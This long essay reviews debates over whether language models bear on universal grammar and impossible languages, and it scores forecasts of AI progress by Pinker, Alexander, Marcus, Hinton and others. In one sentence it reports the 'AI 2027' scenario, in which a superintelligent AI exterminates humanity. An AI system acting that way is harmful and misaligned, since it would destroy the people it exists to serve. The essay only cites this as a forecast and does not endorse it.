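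In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues returned to the classic example. They trained networks on about nine million words of adults' speech to children and tested them on questions like "Is the boy who is sleeping happy?" The networks learned the general statistics of the speech well, but their answers fitted the wrong rule, which moves the first "is", more closely than the correct one. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study never made that mistake. So the argument from scarce input still stands in its original case, at least for networks that learn from transcripts alone.

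Chesi and colleagues tested whether built-in grammar would close the gap. For the 2024 competition, they built into their network an operation like Merge, which in Chomsky's recent theory combines two words or phrases into a larger one. Their model barely reached the baseline on BLiMP. It was unusually consistent, however, choosing the same side over 80% of the time within each type of sentence, though that was sometimes the ungrammatical side. Futrell and Mahowald review other attempts, which made learning from limited text somewhat more efficient but left networks far behind children. They conclude that nobody has shown grammatical structure to be the main thing networks lack. It could equally be sight, conversation or a better general learning method.

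These failures are only weak evidence against universal grammar, because the researchers may have built in the wrong grammar or implemented the right one badly.

### Impossible languages

If people have a universal grammar, there should be languages they can't learn in the normal way. Linguists' usual examples have rules that count words, such as "put 'not' after the third word", because real languages have rules about phrases. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull based their claim about "equal facility" on a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned unnatural versions of English about as well as real English.

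In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim by training GPT-2 models from scratch on the 100-million-word BabyLM collection and on altered versions of it. In some versions, they reversed all or part of each sentence. In others, they shuffled the words, either randomly or by a fixed scheme for each sentence length. In another, they placed an agreement marker exactly four tokens after the verb.

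They measured how well each network predicted new text by its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *P*(wordᵢ | the words before it)

Here *n* is the number of words, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A network that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time.

Reversed English makes for a fair comparison, because a perfect predictor would find it exactly as easy as English. For a sentence of two words *a* and *b*, the rules of probability give

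*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b* | *a*) = *P*(*b*) × *P*(*a* | *b*)

and the same holds for longer sentences. If a network does worse on reversed text, the cause must therefore lie in how it learns. Kallini and colleagues found that the networks learned real English faster than every altered version. They explained several of the differences by a preference for patterns among nearby words. Real languages tend to keep related words together, and some of the alterations pull them apart.

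Bowers and Mitchell objected to the choice of languages. The hardest was English with its words in random order, which leaves no word-order rule to learn, so any learner would do badly. The other very hard language used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, and they compare learning it to learning several languages at once. The networks learned many of the remaining languages almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell think these are the languages that matter, because Chomsky claims that people couldn't learn them.

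The objection to the random language is clearly right. But the original claim was that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and even small differences count against that if they are reliable.

Later studies have had mixed results. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 languages. Networks with GPT-2's design mostly learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but they learned some altered languages more easily than some real ones. In the same year Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of languages and alterations, and found that in most cases the network learned the real and altered versions equally easily. Tianyang Xu and colleagues tried word orders that are rare or unknown among the world's languages. Their networks had trouble with only some of these, and the researchers warned that errors in the altered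 text might explain the trouble.

Wang and Ma (2026) report in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* that a small GPT-2 network did much worse on reversed English, while LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, showed little difference. If this is right, the experiments of 2020 and 2024 may disagree partly because they used different kinds of network. But Wang and Ma trained only one network per condition, and on their larger text collection, a rule that placed "not" according to whether the number of words was odd or even made almost no difference.

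On balance, transformers seem to have a mild preference for language-like patterns, and it is much weaker than universal grammar is supposed to be.

Futrell and Mahowald found only limited and ambiguous experiments on whether people can learn impossible languages. In a 1993 experiment, a man with an exceptional talent for languages learned two of three "impossible" patterns but not the one that depended on counting words. In a 2003 experiment, German speakers learned real and invented rules of Italian and Japanese equally accurately. Brain scans showed activity in a language area for the real rules only, which Bolhuis and colleagues take as proof that the brain distinguishes real rules from invented ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the difference could be due to lack of practice. A decisive experiment would require raising children with an impossible language, which would be unethical.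 Kallini and her colleague Christopher Potts therefore propose using language models to work out which differences are worth testing in other ways.

### The 2026 exchange

In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by Futrell and Mahowald on linguistics and language models, with 25 commentaries and a reply. Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position, arguing that language models don't replace linguistic theory but do undermine one of its main assumptions.

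One argument for universal grammar is that a learner must be restricted, because if it can consider too many grammars, it will memorise the sentences it hears and never find the right grammar. Statisticians used to believe, similarly, that as a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises because the model begins to memorise. But in the late 2010s researchers found that if they kept enlarging a network, the error often fell again. A very flexible network can prefer simple patterns and still be able to represent complicated ones. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that universal grammar is still a possible explanation of how children learn, but no longer a logically necessary one.

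Rawski and Heinz call the middle position an illusion. They argue that the soft preferences depend on hard assumptions hidden in the network's design, and that any learner that does well on some problems must do badly on others. That is true, but those assumptions needn't have anything to do with grammar, and Futrell and Mahowald's argument depends only on that point.

Bolhuis and colleagues, the bluntest opponents, consider language models useless for linguistics. In their view, people build hierarchical structures in the mind, while models only analyse strings of words. They also point out that a computing centre in Memphis needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips, while a brain needs about 20 watts. This comparison is a poor argument because it concerns hardware and would hold whatever grammar the machines had learned. They argue more convincingly that children go through stages in which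 they use constructions that adults don't, and that nothing in a model's training looks like these stages.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that a model trained on strings can represent more than strings. Children learn from sound waves, and nobody concludes that they know only about sound. Researchers have also found hierarchical structure inside language models, and changing that structure changes what the models write.

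In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) argues that we should judge models by how well they use language. Some critics had asked chatbots to diagram a sentence according to minimalist syntax, Chomsky's recent theory, and took their failure to mean that they lacked basic principles of language. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw such a diagram either. If a model uses language well without conforming to the theory, he says, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". He is right that failing the test doesn't show that a model lacks those principles, but a model's success doesn't refute Chomsky's theory, because the theory is about people.

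Ambridge, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, would uninvent language models if he could, but he accepts them as proof that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. He says sceptics had demanded for decades to see a system that could do this.

Some of the best objections come from researchers who also reject universal grammar. Bunzeck and colleagues think children learn language by using it with other people. They cite a study of children learning Finnish and Polish, who hear the "you" forms of verbs very often but master the "I" forms first, presumably because they want to talk about themselves. A computer model trained on similar speech learned the "you" forms first, in line with their frequency.

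Culbertson, Kirby and Smith doubt that learning alone explains why languages are alike, whether the learner is a child or a machine. In their experiments, people learn a tiny invented language and pass on their version to the next person, over many rounds. The language becomes very simple and useless for communication if people only have to learn it, but develops a structure more like that of real languages if they also have to communicate with it. So some of what linguists attribute to universal grammar may come from what people use language for.

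Futrell and Mahowald accept many of these criticisms as proposals for research. They object only to the assumption that the faults of current models, such as training on too much English and too little conversation, are permanent.

### What counts as knowing a language?

Hao thinks neither side can win the debate because they mean different things by knowing a language. Generative linguists usually mean being able to judge whether a sentence is well formed, while researchers who test language models mean giving the better sentence of a pair a higher probability.

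Suppose a child has wrongly concluded that "goed" is acceptable. Hearing "went" teaches the child a correct form, but nobody may ever say that "goed" is wrong, so it's hard to explain how the child learns to reject it. Linguists have used this problem to argue for inborn limits on the rules children consider. The problem hardly arises for a language model, because it only has to assign "goed" a lower probability than "went" and never has to rule it out.

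The two sides also expect different mistakes. "Is the boy who sleeping is happy?" is a natural mistake for a learner who forms questions by moving words. Most language models don't move words, and the wrong question looks unlike ordinary English, so Hao would expect them to choose the correct one even if they had learned nothing about structure. In that case, a correct answer is only weak evidence that a model has learned structure.

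Finally, Hao rejects the choice in the argument's first premise, because every learner uses data and has some inborn or built-in preferences. Ahuja's networks learned to make verbs agree with the subject when the data fitted either rule, so the preference must have come from their design or training method. Linguists could disagree about whether that counts as inborn help or shows that no grammar has to be inborn.

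Hao is right that a model's score alone can't settle the matter, but goes too far in calling the contest futile. Both sides agree that children need far fewer words than models do, and both can study what a learner does after a given amount of input. If a network trained on nine million words of speech to children formed questions as three-year-olds do, generative linguists would have to explain why children need a universal grammar to do so. If networks kept failing in the same places however people trained them, the linguists' opponents would have to explain what children have that networks lack.

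For now, language models have weakened the claim that nobody could learn a grammar without an inborn one, but they haven't shown that children learn without one. Universal grammar could be true of every child and still be useless to an engineer, who can use a trillion words of text instead. A false theory can also be useful. IBM's speech recognisers worked well for years on the false assumption that each word depends only on the two before it.

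Infants provide more direct evidence. According to Howitt and Lidz, infants at 15 or 16 months understand how a verb relates to the words next to it, and a few months later they can connect a question word with a verb further away. Researchers have also built models of learning that explain this order. A child has to know which verbs need an object before noticing that one is missing. A theory of how children learn language should predict such steps, whether or not it includes an inborn grammar.

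## Have theorists of the mind predicted AI's progress well?

Chomsky, Pinker and their colleagues mostly didn't foresee fluent chatbots, and some people take this as evidence that they didn't understand the mind well. Since the 2000s, the best-known cognitive scientists have tended to expect too little of neural networks. But some founders of cognitive science expected far too much of AI, and professional forecasters have recently underestimated its progress too.

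The record is patchy. People repeat the most embarrassing predictions, so the famous ones aren't a fair sample. Many theorists also gave no date for their predictions, or described a flaw in the systems of their day and left readers to infer a forecast.

### Predictions that were too optimistic

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, assumed that people could describe any feature of thought precisely enough to build it into a machine. The writer Robert Wright points out in Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that today's systems did not come about that way. In 1958 two of the participants, Newell and Simon, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Newell and Simon were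 leading theorists of the mind, and their view of thinking as the manipulation of symbols, which computers do well, gave them a reason for optimism.

In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for Rosenblatt's perceptron, expected it to lead to a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper added that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. At the time, Rosenblatt's program was sorting marked cards, and he later compared the journalists to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Phones now recognise people and translate speech using networks descended from the perceptron, but this took about sixty years.

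Hinton, whose first degree was in experimental psychology, believed in neural networks when few others did. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places. Software now matches radiologists at some kinds of image reading, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. But his original advice was about the whole profession, whose future depends on hospitals, insurers and courts as well as on how well software reads images.

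At least one theorist, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, predicted well. From 1965 he argued that most human skill doesn't consist of following rules, so programs made of rules would stall outside small artificial worlds, and they did. He also mocked the chess programs of the day, and lost to one in 1967. By 1992 he doubted neural networks too, because he thought a machine would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. His theory helped him see why rule-based programs would fail, but not that neural networks would succeed.

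### Doubts about neural networks, 2006 to 2015

Futrell and Mahowald collect several doubts about connectionism from the years before deep learning became dominant. In 2006 Nick Chater and colleagues called connectionism "no panacea", because its simulations of language learning mostly used small artificial languages and often scaled poorly. In 2011 Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues cited a "strong consensus" that "symbols and structures are essential for thought". These researchers believed in statistical learning and were not followers of Chomsky, but they preferred models that work out which explanation is most probable. Griffiths et al. (2010) explain that such modellers first ask what problem the mind has to solve and then choose a representation to suit it, while connectionists commit to one kind of representation in advance.

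These statements were fair descriptions of the networks of the time. One of the best text-generating networks of 2011 wrote "In the show's agreement unanimously resurfaced", and its designers called it surprisingly good. Futrell and Mahowald say the progress since then surprised virtually everyone in the field, presumably including many of the people who made that progress.

Berwick et al. (2011), a group that included Chomsky, made a more specific criticism. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen had claimed that a learner could use simple statistics to prefer "Is the boy who is hungry nearby?" to "Is the boy who hungry is nearby?" Their model, which only counted pairs of neighbouring words, chose correctly in 96 of 100 cases. Earlier critics had found that its success was largely an accident of English. "Who is" is a common pair because people ask questions like "Who is that?", which made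 the correct sentence look more probable.

Berwick et al. confirmed this by giving "who" and "that" a separate label wherever those words introduced a relative clause, so the model couldn't confuse the two uses. Its score fell from 96 to 69, and from 87 to 20 on a harder set of sentences. The score of a model that counted groups of three words fell from 95 to 74.

So they were right about models that count short word sequences. But according to Futrell and Mahowald, they also doubted that recurrent networks could ever be much more powerful than counts of word pairs. Within five years, recurrent networks had begun to show grammatical agreement. In 2015 Martin Everaert and colleagues, again including Chomsky, repeated the claim that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without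 built-in grammatical structure. Later networks without that structure learned a good deal about questions of this general type.

The critics were partly right about learning from what a child hears, since networks trained only on adults' speech to children still tend towards the wrong rule for yes–no questions. But they were wrong to extend their prediction to networks trained on any amount of text.

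### Marcus's tests and Hofstadter's alarm

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, has done more than most critics to make his doubts testable. In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two months later, Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. To win, Musk would need AI to pass at least three of these tests by then:

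1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk didn't accept the bet. AI has come closest to passing the fifth test. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A strict judge could still object that the test requires AI to handle arbitrary proofs. The film and novel tests depend on how many mistakes a judge allows, and the programming test requires bug-free code, which human programmers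 rarely write. Nobody seems to have shown a robot that could pass the kitchen test. The bet would therefore still be open, but anyone who took "hitting a wall" literally would hardly have expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five years.

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on a harder set of ten tasks, which include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet favours Marcus if his chance of winning is better than one in eleven, and we can't infer much about his confidence from his taking it.

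Marcus also predicted that larger language models would keep making things up, and so far he has been right. Even Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who expects rapid progress, lists hallucination among AI's remaining limitations in *My AI Opinions*.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind publicly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong. In June 2022 he published absurd questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. But in emails that month, Aaronson writes, Hofstadter was already more frightened than the other sceptics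 were of what such systems would become.

A year later Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines to rival people were very far off. It particularly astonished him that anything like thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, since he had spent his career arguing that the mind depends on loops. In this case we can trace a wrong expectation to a specific part of a theory, because the theorist told us. (He might have been less surprised if he had counted the way a language model reads its own output before writing the next word, which is a loop of sorts.)

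### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

Pinker's 2022 exchange with Aaronson began with GPT-3's blunders but soon turned to what intelligence is. Pinker called the idea of artificial general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and by "using information" he meant computation in his usual broad sense.

On this definition, nobody can say how intelligent a behaviour is without specifying the goal. A basketball strategy may be clever if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose. The environment matters too, since the same strategy can work under professional rules and fail under college ones. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He predicted "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-powerful superintelligence. He expected engineers to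 build the best driver or the best translator, and nobody to care whether the driver could also look after a baby.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. If thinking is computation, as Pinker believes, this should be possible in principle. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the AI would discover special relativity in hours and then general relativity, which took the real Einstein about ten more years, a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Steven Pinker, with thousands of copies of each. He thought that almost anyone would call such a group superintelligent, so whether it can exist is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

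Pinker replied that AI wasn't heading towards a simulated Einstein, because nobody was copying Einstein's brain, and a network trained on physics problems doesn't think by picturing physical scenes. He also argued that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and in Pinker's view, producing such advice in seconds would not make it any better.

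Pinker then argued that finding a good theory depends on knowing where to look, not on speed. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their length. If a theory takes *n* binary digits to write down, there are 2^*n* candidates, so a thousandfold increase in speed lets a blind search handle theories only about ten digits longer. Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed the example, because the simulated Einstein would know where to look as well as the real one and would also be faster.

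Pinker's best argument was that scientists have to wait for experiments. Particle accelerators and clinical trials run at their own pace, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. Computer engineers use a formula for this kind of limit. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

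If thinking takes up half of a project and experiments the other half, making the thinking a thousand times faster only roughly doubles the overall speed. If thinking takes up 90% of the project, the whole goes about ten times as fast. This limit is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence would cure every disease in a week, but not to superintelligence itself. Even a tenfold speed-up of a whole science would be enormous.

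They continued the following month, after the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker defends the use of *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ scores because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. This raised the question of why one couldn't imagine an AI with far more of it. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by Aaronson, Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among people and doesn't explain how minds work. He argued that a car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but an engineer can't design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating overall ratings. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and recognise, although no single technology will ever provide them all.

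Aaronson replied that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have said the same about the computer, asking why one device should play music, keep a calendar and send messages around the world. The sceptic would have been right that each of these was hard, but still wrong about where the technology was going.

Pinker's other example was driving, where he had been too optimistic. He would have expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier, but in 2022 that still looked years or even decades away. Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least in cities for which they had detailed maps. According to Waymo's data, by 2025 its driverless taxis had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where they operated.

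Four years on, Pinker's picture of separate gadgets looks partly right. Driverless cars and protein-folding programs are still specialised. But people use a single chatbot to translate, write programs, answer medical questions and plan holidays, which he didn't expect. He wrote in June 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration. ChatGPT came out five months later, and in 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers for submitting a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The case supports Pinker's doubts about reliability, but it also shows that people clearly wanted to use a text predictor for such work.

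Aaronson had said that by the end of the decade we would know whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. We already know that they can. In autumn 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had solved 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. Pinker's argument about experiments never applied to mathematicians, because they don't have to wait for a laboratory. His argument about search did apply, because the number of possible proofs also grows exponentially, but the systems have evidently learned where to look.

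### The open letters of 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he considers formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever retorts. He agreed that bets are useful but thought they should be on verifiable predictions, not on which speaker persuades the audience. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that he also repeated his admission that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

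Pinker's main theoretical argument had not changed since 2022. He complained that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a quantity that they can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people and finally AI. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

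Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point such systems will surpass people. Steady improvement alone doesn't guarantee this, because a quantity can rise forever without passing a given level, as the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ never reaches 1. But Alexander accepted that progress will eventually level off. He wrote that nobody has a good argument for expecting this at any particular level, such as just below human ability.

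He also argued that Pinker's theory had already failed as a forecasting tool. By his account, Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, when Pinker noted that AI could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. The 2022 discussion included Marcus's finding that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could, and Alexander points out that an internal OpenAI model only slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids.

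Alexander writes that Pinker seemed to find it implausible, at every stage, that AI would get more intelligent. This is fair about the direction of Pinker's errors but exaggerates how firm he was. In 2022 the question was whether each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought huge amounts of training data could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He expected AI to improve but doubted that enlarging this kind of network would fix its common sense, and that doubt was wrong, or at least much too strong.

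Alexander argues that intelligence can be a single scale, citing studies that found a general factor in the abilities of rats, primates and birds. He adds that AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without special training in these skills. The comparison across generations of AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because separate qualities can improve together over time. This year's cars have better engines and better sound systems than the cars of 1990, which is Pinker's point about overall ratings. But a forecaster can use a correlation without explaining it. If the next model improves on most tasks together, as the previous ones did, the forecast hardly depends on whether intelligence is one ability or many.

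Pinker's view does explain why progress is so uneven. The issue of Zvi's newsletter that reports the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also includes a complaint that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing. Someone who thinks of intelligence as one quantity might not have expected both.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) replied in November by examining the forecasts of his critic, Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027". In one ending of that scenario, published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Pinker observes that Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year when they published, and that it was now six weeks away, though he also mentions that their median dates were somewhat later. A single year can be the most likely one even if the event will probably happen after it. Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90%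 of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 passes without AGI, he will have been neither right nor wrong, because judging such probabilities requires many forecasts from the same person.

### A record of the main predictions

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Newell and Simon | Computer chess champion by 1968 | Happened in 1997 | Too optimistic |
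| 1958 | US Navy, in the press | Perceptrons will recognise people and translate speech | Both happened about 60 years later | Too optimistic, though undated |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Rule-based programs will stall outside small worlds | They did | Right |
| 1979 | Hofstadter | Unbeatable chess needs general intelligence | Deep Blue had none | Too pessimistic |
| 2011 | Berwick et al. | Recurrent networks can't do much more than count word pairs | They learned much more | Too pessimistic |
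| 2015 | Everaert and colleagues | Statistics alone can't capture certain questions | Networks learned much of the pattern | Too pessimistic |
| 2016 | Hinton | AI better than radiologists in five to ten years | True of some image reading, not of the job | Too optimistic |
| 2022 | Marcus | AI will fail at least three of five tests by 2029 | One nearly passed, others disputed | Open |
| 2022 | Pinker | Larger GPTs probably won't avoid earlier blunders | They avoided most of them | Too pessimistic |
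| 2026 | Alexander | 50% chance of AGI by 2034 | Not yet due | Open |

### Theory or trend?

Alexander and Pinker forecast in different ways. One way is to infer what a system can't do from how it works. The other is to plot past performance and extend the line. This second method has worked better for neural networks lately, but it has limits too.

Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and computation, are the most reliable trends in AI. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss, which is its average error over a large body of text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But predicting this average doesn't show which abilities will appear. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of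 the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Some jumps of this kind come from simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is *q*²⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
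| 99% | 82% |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will almost always fail a task with many steps, and a critic who tests it may reasonably suspect that it lacks some essential mechanism. Yet steady improvement at each step would be enough to make it succeed most of the time. This may be one reason why so many examples of what AI "can't do" went out of date quickly. It doesn't explain every failure, since some errors come from a mistaken rule that more practice only strengthens.

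Other forecasters extrapolate abilities directly. Alexander relies partly on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The forecast of when models will reach a horizon of one working month depends heavily on which part of the graph one extends. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Reaching a working month, roughly 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings, or about four years and four months at that rate. The most recent models had been doubling their horizon about every four months, which would shorten the wait to about two and a half years.

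Even then, trend forecasters need some theory of what a month-long horizon on software tasks means for a lawyer or a nurse. Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work but is held back by confusion, hallucination and a lack of initiative and situational awareness. He also says the trend could break if AI speeds up AI research, or if AI turns out to need a kind of continual learning that written notes can't replace. A cognitive scientist could help judge the second possibility. Hinton had a reliable trend to work from in 2016, when image recognition was improving every year, but he needed a better theory of what radiologists do.

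Theory is most useful in a forecast when it identifies a limit that doesn't depend on the current design. Pinker's point about waiting for experiments describes such a limit, since any scientist, human or artificial, would have to wait. His claim that networks lacked a model of the world was about what one kind of system had learned so far, which more training could change.

### Were the theorists worse than everybody else?

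Professional forecasters also underestimated AI's progress. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had some of them predict AI's best score on a set of school competition problems in June 2022. The best score at the time was 7%, and they expected about 13%. It reached 50% that June, the same month Pinker wrote that he doubted scaling would fix GPT's blunders.

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

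These forecasters had no stake in universal grammar or mental symbols, so a theory of the mind can't be the main reason people generally underestimated AI's progress. People of all kinds, including the theorists, seem to have expected AI's weaknesses to last longer than they did. Some theorists may have been slower to change their minds because they had a reason to think a weakness was permanent in principle, but nobody has measured this. Hofstadter, who had as strong a theory as anyone, was frightened well before many engineers were.

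These results also don't show that optimists have better judgement in general. Both contests covered a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who guessed high was likely to do well. In 1958, people who believed the enthusiasts would have expected perceptrons to become conscious.

Nobody seems to have asked linguists, psychologists, engineers and superforecasters the same questions about what AI will be able to do by a given date, and then compared their scores. Pinker and Alexander would be good people to start with, since both approve of bets on verifiable predictions.

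## Are language models an example of the bitter lesson?

People who want to build ever larger language models often cite "The Bitter Lesson" as justification. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, argued in late 2026 that every neural network is an example of the lesson. It said scale was the main reason for the progress from GPT-2, which could write coherent sentences, to GPT-6, which can handle Millennium Prize Problems. The view is plausible because linguists and engineers spent decades writing grammars for computers, and then a general-purpose network that learned to predict text outperformed all of those grammars.

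Sutton doesn't think language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he hadn't expected neural networks to be so good at language, and that general methods like search and learning had "totally won" against methods that rely on human knowledge. But he thinks language models also rely on human knowledge, and he expects them to lose to something more general.

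### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton argues that a language model has no model of the world because it learns from text, which shows what people said in various situations. A system that uses reinforcement learning instead learns from the results of its own actions. He argues that a language model can therefore predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

Sutton also thinks language models have no goal, and he likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a real one, because the prediction doesn't affect the text that arrives.

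Sutton says a model in use gets no feedback to learn from, because without a goal no reply is right or wrong. If a user says something unexpected, the model's weights stay the same. Patel points out that models often notice halfway through a maths problem that their approach is wrong and start again, but Sutton still sees no real prediction of what the world will do next. He also rejects the idea that text gives a model useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and a system needs a way to check whether the guess was right.

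Sutton then applies the bitter lesson to language models. They improve as they take in more human knowledge, which feels good, but the supply runs out once they have used what's on the internet. A system that learns from its own experience can always get more data. He expects such systems to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson.

The claim about prediction is the weakest part of this argument. A network trained on conversation transcripts has to predict both speakers, so it learns how people respond to each other. Text also often includes the consequences of actions, such as a glass breaking after somebody drops it. The point about fixed weights is much stronger and applies to nearly all the models people use today.

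The claim that language models have no goal applies only to the first stage of their training. Developers now train them further by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. When Patel raised this, Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers maths a special case, because a machine can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn those of an action in the physical world.

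### Is text built-in knowledge?

Training text probably doesn't count as built-in human knowledge in the sense of Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", because designers don't put its contents into the model themselves. Nobody wrote "Paris is the capital of France" into GPT-3's program, and the network learned it from text. "The Bitter Lesson" also counts speech recognition as a success for the lesson and praises "learning on huge training sets", although people had to transcribe the recordings in those sets. Language models need less of this human work, so anyone who accepts Sutton's original examples should accept language models as well.

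However, Sutton's reason for distrusting built-in knowledge also applies to text. Computation keeps getting cheaper, while the amount people know and write down grows much more slowly. That is a problem whether designers program the knowledge in or a network learns it from text. By 2025 Sutton was using "human knowledge" to mean anything that comes from people, a broader meaning than in his essay.

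More text wouldn't remove every limit, either, because a model would still be learning to predict human writing. A model that reached the minimum loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would do this as well as anything could.

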